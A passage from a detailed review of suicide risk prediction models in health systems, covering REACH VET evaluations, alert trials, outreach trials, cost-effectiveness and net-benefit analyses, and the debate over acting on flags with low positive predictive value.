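Flagged veterans also completed an average of about 0.3 more outpatient appointments over six months, and had 0.08 fewer psychiatric admissions and slightly fewer emergency visits. Among those without a recent safety plan (a written list of warning signs, coping steps and people to call), the share who got one rose by 4 percentage points, or 8 after adjustment. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not change significantly.

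### What a non-randomised comparison cannot rule out

The method assumes that, without the programme, the gap between the two tiers would have changed in the same way in both periods. McCarthy and colleagues checked this assumption using the two years before each flag date and found significant departures from it for every outcome except those about appointments. These departures were close to zero, but a 2-point effect is also close to zero.

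Other events could also have widened the gap. In 2018, in the middle of the evaluation, VA introduced standard suicide screening for all its patients. If this helped the highest-risk veterans more than the next tier, the estimated effect of REACH VET would include that benefit.

The way attempts were recorded could also have biased the result in either direction. McCarthy and colleagues point out that clinicians who are watching a patient closely will notice and record more attempts, which would hide some of the programme's effect. But recorded attempts also feed into the risk score. If staff recorded attempts more fully in 2017 than in 2014, more veterans would have entered the top tier straight after a recorded attempt and then dropped back, which would look like a benefit of the programme.

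Random assignment would have removed most of these doubts. VA could have started the programme at facilities in random order and compared those that had started with those still waiting. Instead, every facility was receiving its full list by February 2017, a few months after the pilot began.

### No fewer deaths

In the 2021 evaluation, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.25% of the equivalent group before the programme. In the next tier, the rate fell from 0.18% to 0.16%. Neither difference was significant.

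Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up to two years and included veterans flagged up to June 2021. They compared the tiers by hazard ratio, the death rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. The top tier's suicide rate over six months was 1.40 times that of the next tier before the programme and 1.65 times during it. The ratio therefore rose by a factor of 1.18, when it should have fallen if the outreach had saved lives.

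| Follow-up | Change in the ratio | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

The two-year result is compatible with anything from a third fewer suicides to a quarter more. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over 12 months. They had about 250,000, from more than four years of the programme and two years of earlier records, so this design is unlikely ever to detect an effect of that size.

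The outreach may work less well for the people most likely to die, who tend to be older and are more often male than those who survive an attempt. Alternatively, the apparent effect on attempts may not have been real.

Even a successful programme of this size could prevent only a few deaths a year. The Harvard researcher Ronald Kessler, who helped to build the model, told Government Executive that the top 0.1% accounts for 2% to 3% of suicides among VA patients. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* reports that the model misses 98.1% of suicides and has a PPV of 0.05%. (The 0.28% over six months is also about 0.05% per month.) In 2021, 2,429 VA patients died by suicide. If outreach prevented one in ten of the deaths among flagged veterans, it would save five to seven lives a year.

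Kessler thinks the VA could reach three times as many of the people who go on to die by suicide, for the same money, by applying a different model to recently hospitalized veterans. The original model does better for veterans who have been in trouble with the law, missing 82.4% of suicides instead of 98.1%.

### The current version

In June 2025, VA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0, which averages several algorithms and uses 650 predictors, up from 61. Its developers built it on the records of more than seven million veterans from 2016 to 2019. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that it identifies more cases than the old model and concentrates risk more strongly in the top tier. After criticism of how the old model treated women, VA added military sexual trauma and violence by a partner as predictors and removed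 race and ethnicity.

Both outcome evaluations predate the new version. Better ranking might help, but the first version already identified a group of veterans with roughly 30 times the average suicide rate. The doubts are about what happened after veterans were flagged.

Politicians have been less cautious. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the 2026 funding law, signed in November 2025, encourages VA to use predictive modelling to prevent suicide. Charles Worthington, VA's chief technology officer, told Congress that the programme had flagged more than 130,000 veterans and was "reducing suicide attempts". The evidence for that reduction is the 2021 comparison.

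The 2022 GAO review is still the main official account of REACH VET, but it covers the old version. A more recent national review, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Staff Training and Lack of Oversight*, examined the suicide screening and evaluation on which follow-up partly depends. It attributed shortcomings in that work to poor training and weak supervision.

### Pop-up alerts at Vanderbilt

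REACH VET has paid coordinators who follow up each case. Most hospitals would rely on the record system to alert whoever is seeing the patient. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of how to deliver those alerts.

Researchers used the live Vanderbilt model, which had ranked patients moderately well outside psychiatry, in three groups of neurology clinics. These clinics did not screen every patient for suicide risk, although some neurological diseases, such as Huntington's, raise it. The model scored patients at check-in. Between August 2022 and February 2023 it predicted a 30-day risk of 2% or more at 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), which involved 561 patients. The system randomly assigned each of these visits to one of two alerts. One was a pop-up window that the clinician had to deal with. The other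 was a line in the side panel of the patient's record that noted a raised risk score and opened the same window only if the clinician moved the cursor over it.

| | Pop-up | Side panel | Year before, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged or similar visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% | not recorded |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 22% | 4% | 8% |

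The pop-up clearly worked better than the side panel, but clinicians still declined or ignored it more than half the time. Only about half of those who chose to assess the patient documented doing so. The side panel did no better than having no alert, and possibly worse.

The trial measured whether clinicians assessed patients and was far too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts. In the 30 days after the visits, the researchers found no recorded attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in either group. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which would mean about 20 attempts in the whole trial. However, under the correction that Walsh and colleagues published for this model in 2021, a score of 3% corresponds to a real risk of about 0.2%, or roughly one attempt. A trial would need well over 150,000 flagged visits in each group to detect a 20% reduction from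 a risk that low.

Clinicians who see many alerts that turn out to be unnecessary start to dismiss them without reading, which is called alert fatigue. If the real risk is 0.2%, about 499 of every 500 pop-ups would concern a patient who does not attempt suicide in the next month. Walsh and colleagues name alert fatigue as the main drawback of pop-ups, but their trial was unlikely to cause it, because about 70 clinicians saw only 289 pop-ups over six months, or about four each. The 42% may be the best response such an alert will get, because clinicians had not yet had time to tire of it.

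### Flags in Kaiser Permanente's clinics

Kaiser Permanente Washington tried the outpatient model from the 2018 study in a mental health clinic, where the PPV is higher. Patients there already filled in the PHQ-9 before each visit, and anyone who reported frequent thoughts of self-harm was supposed to complete the longer Columbia questionnaire. The model added a flag to the clinician's schedule for patients with a predicted risk of at least 3% over 90 days, and clinicians were meant to give these patients the Columbia questionnaire regardless of their PHQ-9 answers.

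Richards, Yarborough and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care*, checked what clinicians did at 161 flagged visits between December 2019 and March 2020:

| Patient's answer to item 9 | Flagged visits | Columbia questionnaire completed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent thoughts of self-harm | 57 | 54 (95%) |
| No thoughts, or infrequent ones | 75 | 10 (13%) |
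| Form not filled in | 29 | 1 (3%) |

The old rule already required the assessment at the visits in the first row, so the flag could add something only at the other 104 visits, where it led to 11 assessments. A model is supposed to be most useful for the patients at those 104 visits, because they have a worrying history but do not report suicidal thoughts on the day.

Eight clinicians and 20 patients gave interviews, and both groups doubted the flag's accuracy. Clinicians also found the record system clumsy and worried about being liable for a risk they now officially knew about. Some patients feared that a flag could lead to treatment against their will. Richards and colleagues concluded that the flag was cheap and simple but ineffective, and that designers should have worked more closely with the people who would use it.

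It is understandable that clinicians pass over such flags. A therapist with 30 appointments a week would get one or two flags a week at the usual top-5% threshold. With a PPV of 5.4%, about one flagged visit every three months would be followed by a recorded attempt, and the therapist might never learn which one.

Other systems have given the scores to different staff. HealthPartners in Minnesota has used the outpatient model since 2019 to help care managers in its insurance arm, who contact patients between visits. In 2021 it also piloted the model in eight primary care clinics as part of a tool for patients with opioid use disorder. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* lists Mayo Clinic among the large systems that have turned to machine learning to predict suicide risk.

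### Outreach that did not reduce self-harm

Even if every alert led to a correct assessment, patients would still need care that works. The best evidence on such care comes from a 2022 JAMA trial that did not use a prediction model, *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*, by Simon, Shortreed and colleagues.

Four US health systems found the participants through routine PHQ-9 forms, by looking for outpatients who reported frequent suicidal thoughts. Between March 2015 and September 2018 the researchers randomly assigned 18,882 of them to one of three groups:

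- usual care, with no contact from the study
- usual care plus an offer of care management, in which staff got in touch to assess the person's risk and then helped to arrange and keep up follow-up care
- usual care plus an offer of online training in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (a treatment that teaches people to cope with intense emotions), with reminders from a coach

Staff made both offers mainly through secure messaging in patients' online records. The researchers assigned people before asking for consent (a Zelen design), so the trial measured the effect of offering a programme, not of completing it. That is the relevant effect for a health system, which can offer a programme but can't make patients complete it.

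Neither offer helped. Care management made no significant difference, and people offered the skills training had significantly more self-harm than those in usual care. Simon and colleagues also report hazard ratios for two other definitions of self-harm:

| | Severe self-harm | Broader definition of self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Care management | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.51) | 1.10 (0.92 to 1.33) |
| Online skills training | 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91) | 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41) |

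On these measures the increase with skills training could be due to chance, though both estimates are in the same direction as the main result. The interval for care management on the broader definition is compatible with a reduction of at most 8%. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes that few people participated much in either programme and that all already had access to specialist care. Low participation can explain why an offer had no effect, but it makes the apparent harm harder to explain.

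The trial matters for prediction models because a flag can prevent attempts only through the care that follows it. If a model with a PPV of 5% flags 1,000 patients, 50 of them would attempt suicide. Care that prevents one attempt in five would prevent 10. Ineffective care would prevent none, even if the model were perfect and all 1,000 patients were in danger. If the care raised the risk by 17%, there would be eight or nine more attempts, and some could be by people who would not otherwise have attempted suicide.

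Psychiatric News (2022) quotes the trial's researchers as saying that the results "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk". They blame the low intensity of the programmes, especially when offered to so many people. REACH VET contacts far fewer people, at higher risk, usually through a clinician they know, and these differences could matter. But only the trial had a randomised comparison group, so its result is a reason to doubt that a phone call and a review of care produced the fall in veterans' recorded attempts.

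### A trial with attempts as the outcome

*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that tests whether using the model's flags affects suicide attempts. It takes place at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners, three of the seven health systems from the 2018 study. More than 50 mental health clinics start with usual care and switch to using the flags in random order, in up to three waves, three to six months apart. The main outcome is fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of a visit.

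The health systems used a staggered design, which VA did not. More clinics received the flags as time passed, so researchers had to separate the effect of the flags from the effects of everything else that changed. This makes the design weaker than one that keeps some clinics without flags throughout, but the health systems' leaders did not want any clinic to wait longer than necessary.

The researchers expected about 395,000 patients, of whom the model would flag 4% to 5%, and planned to finish enrolment in July 2025. Even at this size, the trial can detect only a large effect. Stumbo and colleagues calculate that it has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 1.5 percentage points in the attempt rate. That figure makes sense only for flagged patients, because about 5% of their visits come before an attempt, compared with about 0.6% of all visits. Such a drop would mean preventing nearly a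 third of attempts among flagged patients, so the trial could easily miss a reduction of a tenth.

The trial also adds the flags to unusually thorough care. All three systems already use the PHQ-9 and the Columbia questionnaire, so a flag can change care mainly when a patient has skipped the form or denied suicidal thoughts. In those cases, clinicians at Kaiser Permanente Washington rarely acted on the flag. If clinicians in the trial also rarely do, it could find no benefit without showing whether acting on the flags would have helped.

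### A Dutch hospital and two American jails

Some institutions run into difficulty before anyone sees a flag. GGzE, a mental health institution in Eindhoven that treats about 17,000 patients a year, has built a model to predict suicide attempts and deaths within a month among inpatients with severe mental illness. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) follows the developers, who had records on 5,044 patients from 2015 to 2021.

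The developers had trouble counting suicide attempts. The incident system and the medical director's office gave different totals because the office recorded only severe cases, and clinicians thought even the larger total was too low. The team used software to search the daily notes for missing attempts, but it picked up phrases like "not feeling suicidal" and the standard question on a template, and checking the notes by hand took too long. The software was better at judging the mood of the notes, and the team used that mood as a predictor.

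Clinicians also wanted to understand how the model reached its scores, but the more accurate version was harder to explain. The project's accuracy target was 70% to 90%, which a model that flags nobody could meet. GGzE has not yet used the model in care and plans a small pilot in which clinicians keep full responsibility for decisions.

Xiao, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide Risk Models Are Ready—Our Health Systems Are Not*, argue that models are advancing faster than the shared systems hospitals need to evaluate, choose and maintain them. The Dutch case supports their claim that health systems are not ready better than their claim that the models are, because the Dutch records were not good enough to count the outcome.

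Researchers in the United States want to use the outpatient model in jails, where suicide is the leading cause of death and the rate is about four times that of the general public. Staff usually ask new arrivals about suicidal thoughts in a busy booking area, often within earshot of others, and many people are unlikely to answer honestly. A model that uses past insurance claims does not depend on their answers. *Suicide Risk Screening in Jails* (Comartin, Victor and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test the model on about 6,000 people booked into two jails in a Midwestern state between September 2021 and February 2022. Most had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, so the researchers can apply the model to claims from the five years before each arrest. They will compare its flags with the jails' own screening results, using suicide attempts and deaths in jail and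 up to 13 months afterwards as the outcomes.

The study uses old records, so no one in it gets a flag. The idea is plausible, since the outpatient model needed little more than claims data to reach nearly its full accuracy in the original health systems. But the plan's criteria for success are weak. They require an AUC of at least 0.75 and a PPV above the base rate, and any flag that does better than chance meets the second. The sample is also too small to test predictions of suicide deaths, though it can test predictions of attempts. At four times the national suicide rate, 6,000 people would have three or four suicide deaths in 13 months.

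## Whether a low positive predictive value rules out use

Both sides accept that most flags are false alarms. They disagree about whether a clinic should act on them anyway, and much of that disagreement arises because they have different patients and actions in mind.

### The case against acting on flags

Spittal and colleagues considered two ways a hospital might use an algorithm. The first is screening, in which software searches the records and clinicians assess the patients it flags. The team compared the algorithms with 12 principles that a screening programme should meet. They judged that the algorithms met one, because researchers understand how common suicide and self-harm are, and partly met another, an agreed course of action after a positive result. They judged the other ten unmet, including that the test performs well enough, that patients find the programme acceptable, that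 its benefits outweigh its harms and that someone has worked out its full cost.

The score of one and a half out of 12 is less damning than it sounds. Several of the principles, such as having the staff to follow up every positive result, concern the screening programme rather than the algorithm, and a health system could meet them by building the programme properly. Others are unresolved, such as whether the benefits outweigh the harms, which nobody has shown either way. Still, the principles put the burden of proof on whoever wants to screen, and by that standard Spittal and colleagues are right.

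The second use is rationing, in which the patients with the highest scores get expensive care such as psychiatric admission or intensive case management, and the threshold has to be high because places are few. At the thresholds in the pooled cohort studies, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, and most of the people they flagged would have received care they might not need. Spittal and colleagues conclude that such services "will largely be delivered to the wrong people".

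They estimate that a flag would be clinically useful only with an LR+ of at least 50 where 6.5% of patients have the outcome within a year, or at least 20 where 16% do. Both combinations give a PPV of nearly 80%, a standard that most preventive treatment in medicine would not meet.

Spittal and colleagues would stop ranking people who come to hospital after self-harm by risk. Every patient would get an assessment of their needs and a response to it, treatment for risk factors that can be changed, and aftercare that has worked in trials, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, brief follow-up contact or safety planning. Nielssen and colleagues likewise want mental health services to define an adequate standard of care and try to give it to all their patients. Spittal and colleagues also worry that a low score falsely reassures staff, and that work on prediction distracts hospitals from basics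 such as promptly seeing everyone who has self-harmed.

### What the guidelines recommend

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), England's clinical guidance body, agrees with the critics. Its 2022 guideline on self-harm advises clinicians not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home (summary in the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*). It also advises against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. According to *New guidance for self-harm*, an editorial supporting the guideline, these categories have poor PPVs and lead services to exclude people in the lower groups from care.

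NHS England takes the same position in its guidance *Staying Safe from Suicide*. In *Risk is dead. Long live risk*, Huber, Greiner and colleagues (2025) welcome the guidance's rejection of risk categories but object that clinicians must still write a "risk formulation" for each patient. They want clinicians to write about distress and needs instead. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* notes that guidelines in Australia and New Zealand also advise against using risk assessments for prediction.

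American bodies are more favourable to looking for risk. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends screening all patients over 12 in behavioural health services for suicidal thoughts. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care, concluded in 2022 that there was too little evidence to recommend for or against screening the general population for suicide risk (*Prevalence of suicide risk among a national sample of individuals*). Spittal and colleagues accurately cite the panel as not recommending screening in primary care, but it did not recommend against screening either.

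None of these positions settles what to do with a flag from health records after an ordinary clinic visit. The American positions are about asking patients questions. NICE's guideline covers people who have self-harmed, but only 2% of the mental health visits in the 2018 study followed a recorded attempt in the past year. For patients covered by the guideline, using a flag to prompt an extra phone call, without taking anything away from anyone else, would comply with NICE's rule against denying care on the basis of a score. It would still break the rule against using tools to predict.

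### The comparison with heart disease and stroke

Simon and colleagues conceded in 2018 that a PPV of 5.4% would be inadequate for a diagnostic test, but a risk score is not a diagnosis. They argued that this PPV is as good as or better than those of widely accepted tools that predict strokes and heart attacks. Those tools often count events over many years, whereas the suicide risk score covers 90 days.

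Whiting and Fazel (2019), in *How accurate are suicide risk prediction models?*, give the example of statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. Clinical guidelines suggest considering them for people with a 7.5% chance of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. Of 100 people at that level, more than 90 would have no such event even without the drug. Other preventive treatments start at similar levels of risk. The last four rows come from the US guidelines cited in a 2021 cost-effectiveness study described below:

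| Treatment | Event it prevents | Risk at which guidelines suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Statins | Heart attack, stroke or similar | 7.5% in ten years |
| Anticoagulants, for an irregular heartbeat | Stroke | 0.6% to 2% a year |
| Bisphosphonates, for low bone density | Hip fracture | 0.3% a year |
| Bisphosphonates, for low bone density | Any major osteoporotic fracture | 2% a year |
| Endocrine therapy | Breast cancer | 0.3% a year |

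The cardiovascular risk threshold for statins is about 0.2% per 90 days if the risk is spread evenly over time. A suicide attempt after a flagged mental health visit is nearly 30 times as likely as a cardiovascular event at that threshold. Even a suicide death is about as likely as such an event, since it followed 0.26% of flagged visits in the original study and 0.14% in the later one.

The comparison with statins and anticoagulants shows that a prediction with a PPV of a few per cent can still be useful. It does not show that clinics should act on suicide flags, because trials have shown that these drugs prevent the events they target, and nobody has comparable evidence that contacting flagged outpatients prevents suicide attempts.

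Simon and colleagues also argue from consistency. Their health systems already called for a structured assessment when a patient reported frequent thoughts of self-harm on the PHQ-9, which implies a 90-day risk of 2% to 3%. A clinic that follows this rule would be inconsistent if it refused to assess patients with a predicted risk above 5% on the grounds that most of their flags are false alarms.

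### Probabilities instead of cut-offs

In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024), Seyedsalehi and Fazel object to judging models by sensitivity and PPV. Those measures require a cut-off, which discards information. With a cut-off of 5%, patients with predicted risks of 4.9% and 5.1% get different labels, while patients at 5.1% and 40% get the same one. A clinician who sees the probability can choose a threshold to suit the patient and the decision, such as a higher one for referral when the patient has plenty of support at home. Seyedsalehi and Fazel would therefore assess a model first by its AUC and calibration, and they warn against dismissing an AUC as too low without considering the context. For comparison, the most promising models for predicting death and other bad outcomes in hospital patients with COVID-19 had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.79.

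This is a good argument for showing clinicians a probability, but a nurse who sees a score of 5% must still decide whether to phone the patient, and any rule the nurse follows will have a PPV. The argument also depends on the probabilities being accurate, and they often are not in a new setting. In Vanderbilt's live system, patients with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 0.27%.

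The two psychiatrists accept that alert fatigue is a risk. They wrote in March 2024 that they knew of no study that had measured how using a suicide prediction model affects patients. But they think a low PPV may not matter if a flag does no harm and the care that follows has other benefits.

Xiao and colleagues are more confident and consider the models ready. To help health systems catch up, they propose a federated framework, in which the systems cooperate without merging. The published weights performed poorly at UMass, which supports their case for evaluation. However, better infrastructure for choosing models would not provide a proven treatment to use with them.

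### How accurate a model must be to pay for itself

Ronald Kessler argued in 2019 that the value of a prediction depends on its accuracy, how serious the predicted event is, and how well the available care prevents it. Decision analysis puts numbers on all three and compares the expected results of acting and not acting.

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), Ross, Zuromski, Kessler and colleagues estimated how accurate suicide risk prediction must be to be cost-effective in the United States. They simulated adults with a primary care doctor, of whom about 175 in 100,000 attempt suicide each year, and assumed that 8.8% of attempts are fatal. The yearly risk of an attempt was 15.4% for the 1% of people at highest risk and 0.008% for the bottom 90%.

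In the simulation, everyone the model flags has an extra appointment, which costs $76. The clinic then offers one of two treatments, whose benefit lasts 12 months. Ross and colleagues called a programme cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 for each quality-adjusted life-year gained (a year of life in full health, or its equivalent).

| | Brief follow-up | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
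|---|---|---|
| Content | Safety plan and about four phone calls | About 12 sessions |
| Cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Patients who accept | 99% | 90% |
| Reduction in attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Sensitivity needed, at 95% specificity | 17% (7% to 37%) | 36% (23% to 60%) |
| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

The required PPVs hardly depend on how common suicide is. When Ross and colleagues halved the risk in the population, the sensitivity needed for brief follow-up doubled to 34%, but the PPV needed stayed at about 0.8%. This is because the cost of preventing one attempt depends only on the cost per flag, the PPV and the effect of the treatment. At a PPV of 0.79%, brief follow-up costs about $171 per flagged person and prevents 1.3 attempts per 1,000 people flagged, which comes to about $130,000 per attempt prevented. Therapy costs about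 the same per attempt prevented at its own required PPV. So the critics are right to look at PPV, but on these assumptions it has to be about 1% or 2%, not 80%.

The 2018 outpatient model easily passes this test, with PPVs of 5.4% in mental health clinics and 2.5% in primary care, even though these cover only 90 days and Ross's figures cover a year. But the weakest input to the test is the estimate of the treatment effect. It came mostly from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. Ross and colleagues admit that no one had evidence about outpatients whom a health system contacts unprompted. When they halved the effect, the sensitivity needed rose to 34% for brief follow-up and 74% for therapy. No model in the large outpatient studies reaches 74% at that specificity.

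The 2022 trial of outreach to outpatients with suicidal thoughts suggests a smaller effect than the 17% reduction Ross and colleagues assumed. For care management, even the most favourable end of the trial's range was an 8% reduction in broadly defined self-harm.

In the 2018 study there was about one death for every 19 attempts, so roughly 5% of attempts were fatal, not the 8.8% assumed in the analysis. At that rate, preventing attempts would save fewer lives, so a model predicting them would need a higher PPV. The threshold of $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year is also the top of the usual American range. At $50,000, brief follow-up needs a sensitivity of 57%. Counting patients' time and lost earnings, however, made the requirements less strict. Ross and colleagues thought their results strongly supported pilot programmes but considered it premature to use them to justify a large-scale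 one.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite a second economic model, which evaluates OxMIS, a calculator for people with severe mental illness. In the model, using OxMIS in England's specialist services, with extra care for anyone above a 1% risk of suicide, would save money and slightly improve health.

Spittal and colleagues reply to Ross that a high threshold limits treatment to a few people, and that most of the people who need it fall below the threshold. Both points are true, but they are about how much good the programme does. A person the model misses is worse off only if the clinic would otherwise have offered everyone the treatment, or if staff take the absence of a flag as a sign of safety.

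### A worked example

Of 100,000 mental health visits, the 2018 model flags 5,000, and an attempt follows 270 of those. If the clinic's response prevents one attempt in five, it prevents 54, or one for every 93 flags. (This treats each visit as a different patient. In reality many flags concern the same people, so the clinic would have fewer patients to contact and fewer attempts to prevent.)

The table compares responses to a flag. Most of the therapy figures come from Ross and colleagues. The weaker therapy effect and all the figures for other responses are invented. The last column gives the risk at which a response would cost $130,000 per attempt prevented, the break-even point in Ross's analysis.

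| Response to 5,000 flags | Cost per flag | Share of attempts prevented | Attempts prevented | Flags per attempt prevented | Cost per attempt prevented | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | $100 | 20% | 54 | 93 | $9,300 | 0.4% |
| Phone call, weak effect | $100 | 5% | 13.5 | 370 | $37,000 | 1.5% |
| Therapy, effect as in trials | $1,050 | 48% | 129 | 39 | $41,000 | 1.7% |
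| Therapy, weak effect | $1,050 | 10% | 27 | 185 | $194,000 | 8% |
| Hospital stay | $10,000 | 50% | 135 | 37 | $370,000 | 15% |

A phone call is worth making even if it has only a small effect. A hospital stay prevents the most attempts but is far too expensive, because it is worth its cost only when the risk of an attempt is at least 15%. The average risk after a flagged visit is 5.4%, and even the 0.5% of visits with the highest predicted risk have an attempt rate of only 12.7%. Therapy may or may not be worth its cost, and if nine in ten flagged patients accepted it, the clinic would also have to find staff for more than 50,000 sessions.

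The table leaves out harm. The phone call prevents 54 attempts, but it also goes to 4,730 people who would not have attempted suicide. If it led more than 54 of them (1.1%) to do so, the programme would cause more attempts than it prevented. A friendly call from a known clinician is unlikely to have that effect, but an unwanted hospital admission might, and for admission the limit is 135 people (2.9%). In the trial of online skills training, people offered the training had more self-harm than those in usual care, which is a reason not to assume that the harm is zero.

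### Net benefit

Putting a price on everything is laborious and invites argument about each price. Net benefit, a measure that Seyedsalehi and Fazel recommend, needs only one judgement, the level of risk t at which the clinic thinks that acting becomes worthwhile. For n patients:

net benefit = correct flags / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

If the clinic would act at a risk of 1%, it is willing to make 99 unnecessary calls to reach one person who would attempt suicide. The fraction t / (1 − t) is then 1/99, so 99 false alarms cancel out one correct flag. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero, so a model is useful at a given t if its net benefit is above zero and higher than that of flagging everyone.

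The next table applies the formula to the 2018 results and gives the number of correct flags per 100,000 visits after the deduction for false alarms.

| Risk at which the clinic would act | Flag everyone | Top 25% | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 119 | 366 | 312 | 246 | 99 |
| 1% | −386 | 241 | 263 | 222 | 95 |
| 3% | −2,456 | −269 | 62 | 124 | 76 |
| 10% | −10,424 | −2,234 | −711 | −256 | 4 |

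A clinic that would phone anyone with a 1% risk should flag about a tenth of its visits, twice the usual share. A clinic that would act only at a 3% risk, perhaps because it offers a full assessment, should flag about 5%. If a clinic would act only at a 10% risk, using the model is barely better than doing nothing, even when it flags only the top 1% of visits. The conventional cutoff at the 95th percentile is a reasonable choice for a moderately demanding response, such as a full assessment, but a poor one for a phone call or a hospital admission.

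*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide*, a study of people prescribed treatment for opioid dependence, used the same method for self-harm and suicide within 30 days. At thresholds up to 0.06%, where a clinic would be willing to screen more than 1,600 people for each one who goes on to self-harm, its model did no better than screening everyone. Above 0.06% the model did better, but by 10% it had almost no net benefit.

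Net benefit counts correct flags, not prevented attempts, so it is a reliable guide only if whoever chose t had a realistic idea of how well the response works. If a clinic believes its calls prevent a fifth of attempts but they prevent only a twentieth, it should have chosen a threshold four times as high.

### Where the two sides part

The critics and defenders usually have different actions in mind. Spittal and colleagues describe psychiatric admission, close observation by nurses and intensive community treatment as the classic responses to a high-risk label. Simon and colleagues proposed an assessment or a safety plan, and Ross and colleagues looked at phone calls and therapy. The first three responses need a much higher PPV than the others, so both sides can be right about the actions they discuss.

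They also consider different patients. Spittal, Carter and several of their co-authors study people who come to hospital after self-harm, and they recommend treating everyone in that group. The next table applies the costs and the 17% effect of Ross's brief follow-up to several groups.

| Who gets the brief follow-up | Risk of an attempt or self-harm | Cost per event prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All adults with a primary care doctor | 0.17% in a year | $580,000 |
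| All mental health outpatient visits | 0.62% in 90 days | $160,000 |
| Flagged mental health outpatient visits | 5.4% in 90 days | $19,000 |
| Everyone treated in hospital for self-harm | 16% in a year | $6,300 |

(The table assumes that the follow-up works equally well in every group, which nobody has shown.)

Follow-up after hospital treatment for self-harm is such good value that a hospital has no reason to ration it, and a model would only give it grounds for leaving people out. Follow-up for all primary care patients costs more than four times Ross's limit of $130,000, so a health system has to choose whom to call or call nobody. Follow-up for all mental health outpatients costs only a little more than the limit, and might cost less if the table included attempts after the first 90 days. But clinics would have to call after 100,000 visits instead of 5,000, and few could do that.

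A model can still be useful within a high-risk group, because the intervention may be too expensive to give to everyone. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* starts from the finding that intensive case management is not cost-effective when given to all veterans leaving a psychiatric hospital. Giving it to the 5% with the highest predicted risk would reach between 22% and 32% of those who die by suicide. Critics can fairly object that more than two-thirds of those who die would still go without it.

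The two sides also compare the models with different alternatives, Spittal and colleagues with good care for everyone, and Whiting and Fazel with what clinicians do now. Whiting and Fazel complain that the reviews that dismissed prediction tools never compared them with current practice. In a national survey of psychiatric services in England and Wales, staff had judged more than three-quarters of the people who died by suicide over a ten-year period to be at low or no risk at the last contact. Whiting and Fazel take this to mean that clinical judgement has a sensitivity below 25%, whereas the 2018 model identified 48% of the visits before a death by flagging 5% of all visits. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the survey figure does not show how many other patients staff rated as higher risk and leaves out anyone whose life a high rating helped to save.

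Whiting and Fazel also argue that offering psychological treatment to everyone who self-harms is not feasible at present. Services have limited staff, so family doctors, for instance, have to decide which patients with severe depression to refer to a specialist. Without a model, clinicians make that choice on their own judgement.

That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that abandoning the models would end rationing. It is a weaker argument for using them to find low-risk patients, which Whiting and Fazel also suggest because some models have a high negative predictive value. In the 2018 study, an attempt followed only about 0.1% of the mental health visits in the bottom half of scores, against 0.62% of all visits. A service could save a lot of staff time by doing less for that half. However, 8% of the attempts followed those visits, and NICE forbids withholding care on the basis of a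 low score.

Both camps think software might help choose treatment. Spittal and colleagues suggest that researchers study whether machine learning can identify the risk factors that a particular patient could change, or propose treatments for that patient. The base-rate problem would be milder for these risk factors, because heavy drinking and insomnia, for example, are far more common than suicide attempts. *Precision Medicine for Suicide Prevention* (2025), a commentary in favour of more targeted prevention, similarly starts from the observation that people at high risk differ in their reasons and in how they respond to treatment. A model that matched patients to treatments would also need to show a benefit in trials, but it could make care more effective, which matters as much as the accuracy of the flag in all the calculations above.

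## Ethical questions raised by acting on a flag

Cost-benefit analyses count suicide attempts, staff time and money, but not the distress of an unwelcome call, the risk that someone will be denied a place in a clinic because of a low score, or the fact that most patients never agreed to be scored. Surveys and interviews show how patients and clinicians see these problems, but there is little evidence on how often the harms they fear happen.

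### Harm to people flagged by mistake

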